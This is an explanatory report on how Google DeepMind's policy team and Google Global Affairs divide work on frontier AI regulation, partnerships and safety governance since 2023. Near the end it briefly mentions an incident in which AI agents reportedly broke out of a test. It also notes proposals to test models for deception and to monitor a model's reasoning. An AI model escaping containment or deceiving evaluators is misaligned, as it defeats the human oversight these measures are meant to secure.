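# Google DeepMind's public policy team and Google Global Affairs since the 2023 merger

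## Which two policy organisations did the 2023 merger bring together?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a British company it had bought in 2014, with the Brain team from its own research division. The merger placed a lab with its own policy staff inside a company where Global Affairs already did the same kind of work worldwide. Global Affairs is a company-wide organisation under Kent Walker that covers legal matters, government affairs, content policy, risk and compliance. As far as the public evidence shows, the merger did not combine the two policy organisations.

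### What a public policy team does

A technology company's public policy team tracks laws and regulations that could affect the company, drafts the company's position on them, and argues for that position with the people who write the rules. It makes its case in meetings with ministers, legislators and their staff, in written responses to government consultations, and in testimony at hearings. Trying to change a particular bill or decision is usually called lobbying, and companies often pay outside firms to do some of it.

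In a recent case, Google told the Australian Senate that it might have to shut everyone under 18 out of Gmail to comply with the age checks in a bill called the Digital Duty of Care (Stan, 2026, *Google warns Australian safety bill could block teens from Gmail*). Teja and Krishnan (2026), in *Google Says Australia's Online Safety Bill Could Force Limits on Teen Gmail*, attribute the warning to Rachel Lord, Google's head of policy for Australia. Before Lord could give it, someone had to read the clause on age checks, work out what compliance would mean for Gmail, and settle on an objection that the company was willing to defend in public. Policy staff may also get involved before a bill has a fixed text. In September 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) described Google as helping to draft chatbot safety laws in US states while seeking exemptions from them.

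An AI lab gets different questions. In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked Google DeepMind to explain its approach to seven areas of safety for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Google DeepMind (2023) answered the following month with a long paper on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, protects their underlying files from theft and reports on their limits. Much of the paper covers methods the lab was still developing for models it had not yet built. Someone who knows Gmail and Australian law would have needed a great deal of help from researchers to write it, which is one practical reason for a lab to employ its own policy staff.

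### Global Affairs under Kent Walker

Walker, a former federal prosecutor who had held executive posts at Netscape, AOL and eBay, joined Google in 2006. The clearest public descriptions of his remit are short biographies published by conferences and trade bodies, and they differ by date. Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Kent Walker*, from 2022, describes him as president of Global Affairs and chief legal officer, overseeing legal matters, government affairs, content policy and philanthropy. TechNet's *Kent Walker*, an undated biography from a US industry group, lists the same four areas. By 2026 the list had changed. GASA's *Kent Walker*, a speaker biography for an anti-scam organisation, omits philanthropy and the title of chief legal officer, and lists content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and "legal, risk, and compliance matters".

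The addition of risk and compliance matters for AI because Google had been moving its AI reviews toward compliance. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reported that the company had moved its Responsible Innovation team, which ran ethics reviews under the AI Principles, into a company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google adopted the AI Principles in 2018 as a charter to govern its work on AI. Walker's 2022 biography does not mention compliance, so placing the office in Global Affairs at that date would be a guess.

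Karan Bhatia has led government affairs, the lobbying arm of Walker's organisation, since Google hired him in June 2018 from General Electric, where he had overseen more than 100 government affairs staff in 35 countries. The post had been vacant for some time, according to Axios' *Google hires GE's Karan Bhatia as Global Head of Policy*, and Walker, then general counsel, spoke for the company about the appointment. An undated biography, World Economic Forum's *Karan Bhatia*, puts his team at 450 people in more than 50 countries. He still held the job in September 2023, when another biography, ITU's *Karan Bhatia* (2023), described him as principal adviser on policy to Google's chief executive, board and senior management.

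The latest dated evidence is from January 2026, when Bhatia, as global head of government affairs, announced that John Connell, chief of staff to a Republican senator, would lead the team for the United States and Canada. Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role* (2026) also lists the subjects that team lobbies on: AI, quantum computing, trade, content moderation, health technology, privacy, children's online safety and taxes. DeepMind's policy staff, by contrast, worked only on AI.

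### The 2019 reform

Bhatia made his main change to the organisation in his first year. In February 2019 he told staff in an internal email, obtained by Axios' *Scoop* (2019), that "Public Policy" would become "Government Affairs and Public Policy". He said the new name reflected a growing focus on the governments that would regulate the next generations of technology. Reuters' *Google policy head retools team for global lobbying push* (2019) gave a fuller account in June.

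Until then Google had organised its policy staff by region because it had expanded gradually into new countries. The regions coordinated little, and several might be drafting proposals on the same problem. Bhatia moved the drafting to what he called "centres of excellence", each responsible for one issue, such as data privacy rules, competition law or economic policy. The regional teams were then to spend more time with lawmakers and regulators. Leslie Miller supervised the centres, and Wilson White ran the teams that passed insights to YouTube, Google Cloud and other business units. Both reported to Bhatia, as did the four regional heads.

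Bhatia had room to do this because Google had suffered a run of defeats. It had lost policy fights over copyright in Europe and censorship in Asia, and in September 2018 it declined to send a top executive to a Senate intelligence committee hearing, where senators left an empty seat for the company. Bhatia wanted the business units and their leaders to do more of the lobbying on matters that affected them, and Reuters' sources thought the units might later hire lobbying firms directly. He also began cutting Google's central roster of lobbying firms, and threatened to drop as many as 20 of the 26 US firms it had used the year before.

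Most of the detail comes from people Reuters did not name, and Google declined to comment. But the email and the anonymous accounts agree on the main point, that central teams organised by issue did the drafting and regional teams did the persuading. This design suits a company that faces similar bills in many countries, because it can make the same argument everywhere, but it leaves less room for a unit that wants to take its own position. Neither Axios nor Reuters mentioned DeepMind or a centre for AI, and both reports describe 2019, so they are weak evidence of how the team worked at the time of the merger four years later.

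### DeepMind's policy staff and the bid for autonomy

Much less is public about the people who did this work at DeepMind. An undated OECD biography, *Jennifer Bernal*, describes Bernal as acting head of policy and partnerships at DeepMind, working with governments and the policy community on the governance of new technologies. It uses the old company name, which suggests that it predates the merger. Part of Bernal's job was to ensure that DeepMind's research reflected the public interest in safe and ethical AI. Bhatia's biographies describe no work so closely tied to research.

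Before joining DeepMind, Bernal worked on media and intellectual property policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in Google's own policy team, after earlier policy posts in California and Washington. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, moved the other way, announcing in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy role at Google. The two staffs therefore had some ties before 2023, and DeepMind's policy team had Google experience even while it was separate.

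DeepMind's leaders had meanwhile spent years seeking more independence from Google for the whole company, but the talks failed in April 2021. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays a May 2021 story by Parmy Olson in The Wall Street Journal, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put in. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises the same story, notes that another option was a partial spin-out.

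A DeepMind spokesperson did not deny the talks, and said the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and kept its operational autonomy. The spokesperson did not mention legal independence. This matters for the policy staff because a parent company, in this case Google's parent Alphabet, can take back the operational autonomy it grants. A separate legal structure might have given DeepMind's leaders some formal ground to resist a later decision to move a team. Because DeepMind had no such structure, Google's management could decide where the policy staff sat.

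### The council that took over ethics oversight

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. Nobody outside ever learned who sat on it, although The Economist reported in 2019 that the board would own any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Olson also reported in her story that a different board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work, and she later identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council. She did not report what had become of the original board.

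Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes that council as the top of a three-level system for applying the AI Principles. Specialists inside product teams reviewed a project first. Dedicated review bodies, including the central Responsible Innovation team and committees for areas such as health and cloud computing, came next. The council handled cases these could not settle or that were likely to set a precedent. Its members were senior product, research and business executives who served in rotation. In 2018 it backed a proposal from Google Cloud not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and ruled that research could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch such a model without a full review.

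Google's description of the council does not name a chair, but according to Walker's biographies, he took the post after overseeing the creation of the AI Principles in 2018. The dated biography is from 2022, so he was probably chair when the oversight of DeepMind changed hands, two years before the merger. If he was, the head of Google's lobbying and legal work also led the body that decided the hardest questions about DeepMind's technology. He would have had a say in what the lab could release, but no evident say in what DeepMind's policy staff told governments, which the council did not oversee.

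DeepMind also kept reviewing its own work. In its 2023 reply to the British government, Google DeepMind wrote that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders, had been meeting regularly for more than five years. Google's council therefore seems to have been added above an existing body rather than replacing it.

The council's name has since changed, though the record is incomplete. The same reply refers to a "Responsible AI Council" of senior Google executives that assesses new and high-risk issues. Google's annual report for that year, *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), mentions only "senior-management oversight" in its governance chapter. Walker's 2026 biography, as GASA published it, repeats the old sentence about his chairmanship almost word for word, but replaces "Advanced Technology Review Council" with "AI Responsibility Council".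 The simplest explanation is that Google renamed the council, perhaps twice. But Google does not appear to have announced a renaming, and the lab wrote in 2023 that Google "has established" the Responsible AI Council, which could equally describe a new body that took over the old one's work. The similarly named Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was a separate panel of outsiders that Google set up in 2019 and abolished on 4 April of that year.

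### What Google announced in April 2023

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023, in two notes to staff that it also published. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate" progress. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented the move as an attempt not to fall behind in the AI race.

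Pichai's note in *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis) covered senior leadership. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, became chief executive of the new unit. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research, which the Brain team was leaving. Google Research would now report to James Manyika, alongside the Tech & Society teams he already ran, and it kept its work on responsible AI and areas such as privacy, health and quantum computing.

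In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis said that Eli Collins would join his leadership group as vice-president of product and Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research. Hassabis wanted to "simplify the way we make decisions", and he promised staff early answers about what the change would mean for their teams.

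Neither note mentions policy staff, Walker, Bhatia, Global Affairs or the council that had been overseeing DeepMind's ethics since 2021. Both promise to develop AI responsibly, but the posts they fill are in research and product. The omission is compatible with several arrangements, including one that Google had settled privately and saw no reason to publish. Most likely nothing changed at first, with Hassabis still in his job and DeepMind's policy staff doing the same work for a larger lab. The Brain team, as part of Google Research, had presumably relied on Global Affairs for its dealings with governments. Six months later, the lab replied to the British government under its own name and described its own review council alongside Google's, which fits this reading.

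## Who runs policy inside Google DeepMind, and how is the work divided with Global Affairs?

From the merger until at least the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's policy staff appear to have reported to the lab's own managers. By early 2026 Owen Larter led them, almost certainly under Tom Lue, a lawyer, who probably reported to Lila Ibrahim, one of the lab's most senior executives. Google does not appear to have published an organisation chart, so the evidence for this reporting line is job titles and biographies, which rarely name a manager.

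### From Lundblad to Larter

Nicklas Lundblad was director of public policy in 2023, the year of the merger. Impact CEE's conference biography from that year, *Nicklas Lundblad*, describes him as responsible for the lab's policy strategy and engagement. He had come from the payments company Stripe and had earlier been Google's vice-president of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Like Jennifer Bernal, DeepMind's former acting head of policy, he had already worked in the central organisation.

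Ibrahim, who had been chief operating officer since 2018, oversaw policy. Two biographies from her time in that job list what she ran. The World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* includes policy, governance and ethics, communications and operations. The Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*, from 2025, includes legal, government relations, external affairs, and ethics and responsibility. The Milken Institute, a US think tank, says that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not verify them. The list is still good evidence because Ibrahim knew which departments she ran.

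Lue's position changed more than hers in these years. He had clerked for Justice Sonia Sotomayor at the US Supreme Court and served as deputy general counsel at the White House budget office. He then advised Google on AI law and policy as a senior counsel, and became deputy general counsel at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. In December 2023 he was the lab's general counsel and head of governance, according to *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Tom Lue*, a POLITICO newsletter interview (Robertson, 2023). By 3 September 2025 he was vice-president of Frontier AI Global Affairs (Mayer Brown, *Leadership in the Law*). In that job he oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to an undated Stanford biography, *Tom Lue*. Despite its name, Frontier AI Global Affairs was inside the lab, separate from Walker's organisation.

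The earlier title does not include public policy, which was Lundblad's job at the time. Between December 2023 and September 2025, Lue either took over the policy staff or was given a title that reflected a responsibility he already had. The second is quite possible, because he was speaking for the lab on policy well before the change. He told Robertson that governments needed more AI expertise, and that polarised debate about existential risk could overshadow the more immediate risks of existing systems. In May 2024, before a government summit in South Korea, the lab published its statement on international cooperation, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, under his name (Lue, 2024).

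Larter came from outside Google. According to the Ditchley Foundation's undated biography, *Owen Larter*, he had spent 11 years at Microsoft, where he developed its frontier AI policy team. His title at the lab was senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs, according to a February 2026 interview, reposted as Infinity Compliance's *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, and the 2 June introduction to a podcast by Frazier and Larter (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. He was already co-signing the lab's announcements in December 2025. The biographies do not date Lundblad's departure, so someone else may have held the post between Lundblad and Larter.

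According to his biography, Larter is responsible for the lab's policy and public affairs work worldwide, including its attempts to shape regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The biography does not name his manager, but he probably reported directly to Lue, who oversaw the public policy team that Larter led.

Some of their colleagues had backgrounds closer to government or research than to lobbying. Séb Krier, the lab's frontier policy development lead, had been head of regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Foresight Institute. Lucy Lim, a research scientist in the Frontier Safety and Governance team, had worked on emerging technologies for NATO's chief scientist, according to INSA. That team's name matches one of the areas Lue oversaw.

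### The changes of early 2026

In January 2026 Ibrahim left her post as chief operating officer to become the lab's first chief AI readiness officer. TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026), a profile for which she gave an interview, describes the job as anticipating what AI may be able to do in future, making sure her teams have researched the implications, and being ready to test and help set policies when those abilities arrive. She also works with governments' AI safety institutes. *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* (Royle, 2026) confirms that she still held the post on 12 August.

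Neither article lists the teams she led, but Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim* does. It is a page on a recruitment data site that seems to have copied her professional profile in about April or May 2026. According to the profile, she led Frontier AI Global Affairs, the responsibility team, a "Strategic Initiatives & Public Engagement Lab" and an "Impact Accelerator". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the responsibility team had roughly 90 people, who tested models for severe risks and studied their effects on users, and that Google was moving the team to Global Affairs by the end of August.

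The site is a weak source, and its heading wrongly calls Ibrahim chief executive, but the list is probably right. The duties TIME describes need policy staff and people who test models, and Ibrahim had been responsible for legal, government relations and responsibility work as chief operating officer. TIME's interview is the closest to first-hand confirmation. If the list is accurate, the January change ended her responsibility for running the lab day to day and left her in charge of policy.

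On 18 March Hassabis announced that Jasjeet Sekhon would join as chief strategy officer. Sekhon had been a professor at Yale and chief scientist at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader* quotes Hassabis as writing that Sekhon would "partner with me on strategy cutting across research, commercialization, policy and more". Business Today went further, reporting that Sekhon would be responsible for the lab's research efforts, commercialisation and policy. That would have put Sekhon in charge of research at a lab that already had a chief technology officer.

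The appointment does not seem to have changed the reporting line. Larter still had his title in June and Ibrahim still had hers in August, and neither Hassabis nor the press described Lue's group as reporting to Sekhon. The appointment probably did change the advice Hassabis received, because he now had a senior colleague whose job included policy and who could join the discussion without going through Ibrahim or Lue. The arrangement was only a few months old in August, when Hassabis became the lab's chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge under Pichai, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

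### Did Lue or Larter report to Walker?

No public source shows that either of them formally reports to Walker. Their biographies do not mention him, and the profile of Ibrahim suggests a reporting line that stayed inside the lab.

A weaker tie is plausible on the legal side. Companies commonly expect a business unit's lawyers to answer in part to the group's top lawyer, because the group bears the consequences when a unit breaks the law. Lue ran the lab's legal team and had earlier been a senior counsel at Google, presumably in Walker's department. He could have answered to Walker on legal questions and to Ibrahim on everything else. This is a guess from ordinary corporate practice, and it would not extend to Larter, who worked on policy.

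### What the job advertisements describe

Three job advertisements describe the policy work in more detail than the biographies do, since the lab had to be specific enough to attract the right applicants. They describe the work the lab wanted people to do, which may differ from what those people went on to do.

The earliest advertisement, for Google DeepMind's *Head of Frontier Policy Partnerships*, dates from about July 2025. It describes a new group within the frontier policy team that would build relationships with governments in priority countries. The head of the group would help these governments adopt AI in public services and scientific research, and prepare them for artificial general intelligence. The advertisement also describes the partnerships as a way to "land our public policy positions", and Google DeepMind wanted someone who could spot commercial opportunities in policy discussions.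 The job therefore combined helping governments use AI, trying to influence their rules, and looking for opportunities to sell to them, which a larger company might keep separate. The person hired would work with senior leaders across "the broader Google ecosystem", which could include Global Affairs, though the advertisement does not name it.

Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 29 May, is a job advert for someone to help build a team that prepares the lab's executives for meetings with governments. The job includes planning each executive's engagements over the long term, drafting briefings and speeches, and advising executives in person when they travel. The advert lists Communications and several executive offices as partner teams but does not mention Bhatia's government affairs organisation. DeepMind would have had less need for this post if it had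 relied on Bhatia's staff to prepare its leaders.

Google's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 4 July, is the most technical of the three. The manager would represent the lab at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI labs on whose board Larter sits. The manager would also set up procedures for governments to evaluate models in classified and unclassified settings, work out how companies should disclose incidents across borders, and define who should audit advanced systems and what access auditors should have. The job also includes turning emerging standards into practices that engineers follow when they launch a model. Someone working only on legislation would rarely need to do this, and it is easier from inside the lab.

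None of the advertisements includes competition law, copyright, privacy or litigation among its tasks.

### The division of labour by task

The table shows the arrangement before the August 2026 changes. It draws on these advertisements, the biographies and the earlier evidence on Global Affairs.

| Task | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs | Do both work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier regulation | Larter's team, in the US, UK, EU and elsewhere | Government affairs lobbies on AI among other subjects | Yes |
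| Standards bodies | Frontier Model Forum seat; standards manager advertised in July 2026 | Trust and Safety promises to help set standards | Yes |
| Government model testing | Work with the UK's testing institute since 2023 | Trust and Safety tests models; no known role in government tests | In part |
| Executive engagement | The lab's own executives | Google's chief executive, board and senior management | Yes, for different executives |
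| National partnerships | Larter's team leads | No named role | Not shown |
| Competition | No task found | A central policy team, as of 2019 | Not shown |
| Copyright | No task found | Probably, from its remit and past lobbying | Not shown |
| Privacy | No task found | A central policy team in 2019; US lobbying in 2026 | Not shown |
| Litigation | Lue's legal team, role unknown | Walker's legal department | Possible |

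The lab and Global Affairs overlap most on regulation, since Bhatia's US team and Larter's both work on AI rules in the United States. In a workable split, the lab would handle rules on how companies develop and test the most capable models, and Global Affairs would handle rules on products such as Gmail or a chatbot for teenagers. The advertisements fit that split, but Google does not seem to have stated it, and many bills cover both subjects.

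On standards and testing, the lab's work overlaps with that of Trust and Safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services. Press reports placed it inside Global Affairs in 2024. In April of that year the company moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to the lab to bring them closer to model development. Google's *Building for our AI future*, which announced the move, said other responsibility teams had recently gone to Trust and Safety, where the company was investing more in AI testing. Both organisations therefore tested models. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, also signed the foreword to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), which promises partnership with governments and further work on standards. That promise is less specific than the lab's advertisement, which names the standards bodies and the subjects to negotiate.

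The evidence for the bottom four rows is weaker, mainly Walker's legal remit and Bhatia's 2019 reform. The lab's lawyers may well have worked on these subjects without any public sign. Copyright is the least certain, because a rule about which works a company may use to train a model would directly affect the lab.

### The British partnership

The British government made separate arrangements with two parts of Google in 2025. In July it announced a partnership with Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations. According to the government's press release, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, Google Cloud would help public bodies replace old computer systems and aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. A Google Cloud executive spoke for the company, and Google DeepMind had a supporting role, advising the government's technical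 experts on new technology.

In December the positions were reversed. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out a partnership in which the lab leads and Google Cloud appears once. It covers three areas:

- **Public services.** The lab and Google Cloud would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. The lab would also seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.
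- **Science.** British researchers would get priority access to the lab's scientific models, including AlphaGenome for studying DNA and WeatherNext for forecasting.
- **Security.** The lab would give the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, priority access to its frontier models. It would also share information on signs of accelerating AI progress and on economic effects.

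The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It commits neither side to spend money, and it states that taking part will not help or harm the lab when it competes for government contracts. That clause matters because Google Cloud was seeking business from the same government. A "Gemini for Government" product would presumably have to go through the normal purchasing process, even though the idea appears in an agreement with the lab.

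The UK government confirms on the accompanying page that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Hassabis signed the memorandum. But the legal party on the company's side is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which the memorandum calls "Google DeepMind". Google's central lawyers might therefore have reviewed the document, although Lue's team could have reviewed it alone.

The lab announced the deal a day before the government published the memorandum. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) promised an automated laboratory for materials science in Britain in 2026. It also described Extract, a tool already on trial that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data in 40 seconds instead of up to two hours. The other two authors were Larter and the research executive Pushmeet Kohli.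 Because Larter co-wrote the announcement and his biography says that his team leads the government partnerships programme, his staff are the most likely to have negotiated the terms.

Larter also co-wrote *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which announced a second memorandum, on research with the institute. According to the announcement, the lab and the institute had worked together on testing the lab's most capable models since the institute began in November 2023. The new agreement added joint research, for example on monitoring the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The lab would share proprietary models and data with the institute, and the two would publish joint reports.

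Global Affairs does not appear in either memorandum announcement, the text of the December agreement, or the UK government's press release on it, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*. The release presents the deal as the latest in a series of Google commitments to Britain, after the July agreement and a £5 billion investment. A company making several commitments to one government within six months would normally coordinate them, and Bhatia's regional staff would be the natural people to do it. Their absence from the documents shows only that the lab was the public face of this agreement.

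### The partnership with India

The lab extended the programme to India in February 2026, during an international AI summit there. Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli (2026) announced in *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* that the lab, Google Research and Google.org (the company's philanthropic arm) would work with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government funder of science. Indian researchers would get training, mentoring and access to AlphaGenome and other tools. Another partnership, with a government-backed network of workshops in more than 10,000 schools, would build an AI assistant for students. The announcement does not identify who signed for either side.

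Larter did the public explaining. In his February interview, he argued that companies building frontier systems have a responsibility to tell governments what the technology can do and where it is heading.

Google Cloud has no stated role in the Indian partnership. The money mentioned in the announcement comes from Google.org and includes a $30 million global competition for scientific projects. This may have given Global Affairs a role it lacked in the British agreement. Walker had once overseen philanthropy, but it is unclear whether he still did that February.

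## How does Google reach a company position on frontier AI?

Google has published very little about how it decides what to tell governments, though it has published a fair amount about how it decides whether to release an AI model. The best evidence of how it reaches policy positions is the names on its statements and two episodes in 2026 in which Google DeepMind and the wider company dealt with the same issue.

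### The councils and what they decide

The lab's longest-standing review body is the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as an internal group that evaluates the lab's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams doing the work. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The lab probably wrote the page before January 2026, because it lists Ibrahim as chief operating officer, a post she left that month. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the lab's co-founder Shane Legg, works with the main council on extreme risks from future systems.

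The page does not explicitly give either council the power to block a release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the responsibility report with Laurie Richardson's foreword, the lab's Launch Review forum approves new models. Other reviews cover the much larger number of applications that Google builds on those models.

In the report, Google also describes an AGI Futures Council made up of senior management and members of Alphabet's board. The council makes recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, and its topics include agreement on national and international standards. Of the forums in the report, it comes closest to public policy, but its role is to advise the board and management.

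Kent Walker's AI Responsibility Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council are both missing from that account. Walker became chair of the company-wide AI Responsibility Council some time after 2018, according to the undated biography that GASA published, but Google does not appear to have published a current description of what that council decides. Google wrote in an older, undated summary of its AI Principles reviews that a council of senior executives, presumably Walker's, decides cases that might affect several products. The summary's examples are all technologies and products, not bills or consultations.

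Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets out the lab's rules for severe risks. The rules rely on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. The lab may still release a model that has reached such a level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, that judgment can take into account whether rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

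The framework does not name the person or body that makes that judgment. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". An escalation could end with Walker, who oversees legal and compliance matters for the whole company, or stay with the lab's own lawyers and managers. Under the framework, the lab also aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that the lab has not mitigated. The framework does not specify who would make that decision either.

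All these bodies review models, research or products. Somebody at Google must also approve consultation responses and decide which bills to back, but the company has not identified a forum for these decisions. In June 2026 Frazier and Larter discussed policy formation inside frontier AI companies on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, in an episode about the lab's approach to governance. The published summary lists the topic but does not describe how Google approves a position.

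### Who signs the company's statements

Walker signs many of the company's statements on American law. A month after the merger, he introduced a white paper of policy suggestions in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). The following year, as state legislators from Connecticut to California were proposing AI laws, his *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024) defended the federal government's approach and cited five bills then before Congress. On 25 June 2026, Google published another white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026), which Walker introduced in a short post, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

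The statements that the lab's staff have signed are mostly about safety methods, standards and international cooperation. In his post before the Seoul summit in May 2024, Lue proposed making an international scientific report on AI safety permanent, loosely following the model of the UN panel that assesses climate science. He also wanted governments to agree on a plan for standard safety tests, and warned that inconsistent national testing rules could harm both safety and innovation.

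Lue was also the lab's spokesman when it published the second version of its safety framework in February 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) gives his title as general counsel and head of governance, so his move to Frontier AI Global Affairs came, at least in name, between then and September. Three lab executives in charge of security, responsibility and AI safety announced version 3.0 when it was published that September, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Owen Larter discussed standards, including their relationship to the European Union's AI Act, with Allen in the podcast episode *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*.

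Who signs a document may depend more on its audience than its subject. Walker signs when Google addresses American legislators about a general framework for AI, even where the lab has the expertise, while the lab itself addresses summits, standards bodies and other researchers. The signatures do not quite fit a split in which the lab handles rules for the most capable models and Global Affairs handles rules for products. The 2026 white paper covers children's safety, copyright, energy and jobs, as one would expect from Walker's organisation, but its first set of proposals is about frontier models.

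A signature shows who took public responsibility for a statement, but not who drafted it or who could have stopped it from going out. A company president is unlikely to have written a white paper on this many subjects alone. Google acknowledges in the paper that it draws on the lab's frontier governance work, including lessons from using the safety framework. Some of Lue's concerns from 2024 also reappear. He wanted to avoid conflicting national tests, and the white paper proposes that governments accept each other's checks on frontier models. Lue's team may have supplied that idea, though a company selling the same model in many countries would have wanted it anyway.

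### Two plans for a "FINRA for AI"

The clearest comparison between the two organisations comes from the summer of 2026, when Walker and Demis Hassabis published similar proposals within three weeks of each other. Both proposals cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it.

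The June white paper sets out Walker's proposal for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) and lists several models for it, including FINRA and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a "Standards Body" for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay in his newsletter. The essay does not mention FARO or the white paper.

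In both plans, industry would provide most or all of the money, so that the body could afford leading technical experts, and the US government would oversee it. Both would start in the United States, with international agreement as a later goal. The plans differ more on what the body would do.

| | Google's white paper, June 2026 | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Possibly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at first, then a test of capabilities | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks, which the body would update |
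| First step | Yearly outside audits of whether a lab follows its own safety framework | Labs voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release |
| Before a release | The lab attests that it has followed its framework | The body reviews the model |
| Later | Labs could have to submit models to audits against technical standards | Models would have to pass the assessment before release in the US |
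| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Slowing development | No such power in the proposal | The body could coordinate a slowdown among labs |

The two proposals differ mainly in what would be checked first. Under the white paper, an auditor would first check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Audit reports would go to FARO in confidence, and the company could answer the findings before the auditor finalised them. Hassabis wanted the new body to examine the models themselves from the start, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception. It would develop the tests with the labs at first, then write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

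The two plans are closer than they appear in the table, because the white paper also proposes that labs give the US government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security. Google treats this as a separate programme that FARO would complement. Outsiders might therefore test a dangerous model before release under either plan, but only Hassabis's plan would eventually require the model to pass before it could be sold.

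In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and hoped it would be working before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the body. Hassabis does not name an agency in the essay, while the white paper suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments.

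Even Hassabis's version was milder than what some competitors wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

On 28 July, *Scaling Laws* released an interview with Walker by its host, Kevin Frazier. Walker defended FARO as Google's proposal and did not mention Hassabis or the essay. Frazier asked whether a recent incident in which AI agents had broken out of a test called for something more drastic, such as a kill switch. Walker replied that FARO would complement testing by classified government agencies and the national laboratories, and that a "lighter touch approach" would keep American models at the cutting edge. He did not reject a coordinated slowdown, which Frazier had not raised. Still, his emphasis was quite different from that of Hassabis, who had written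 two weeks earlier that the field was not giving itself enough time to deal with the risks.

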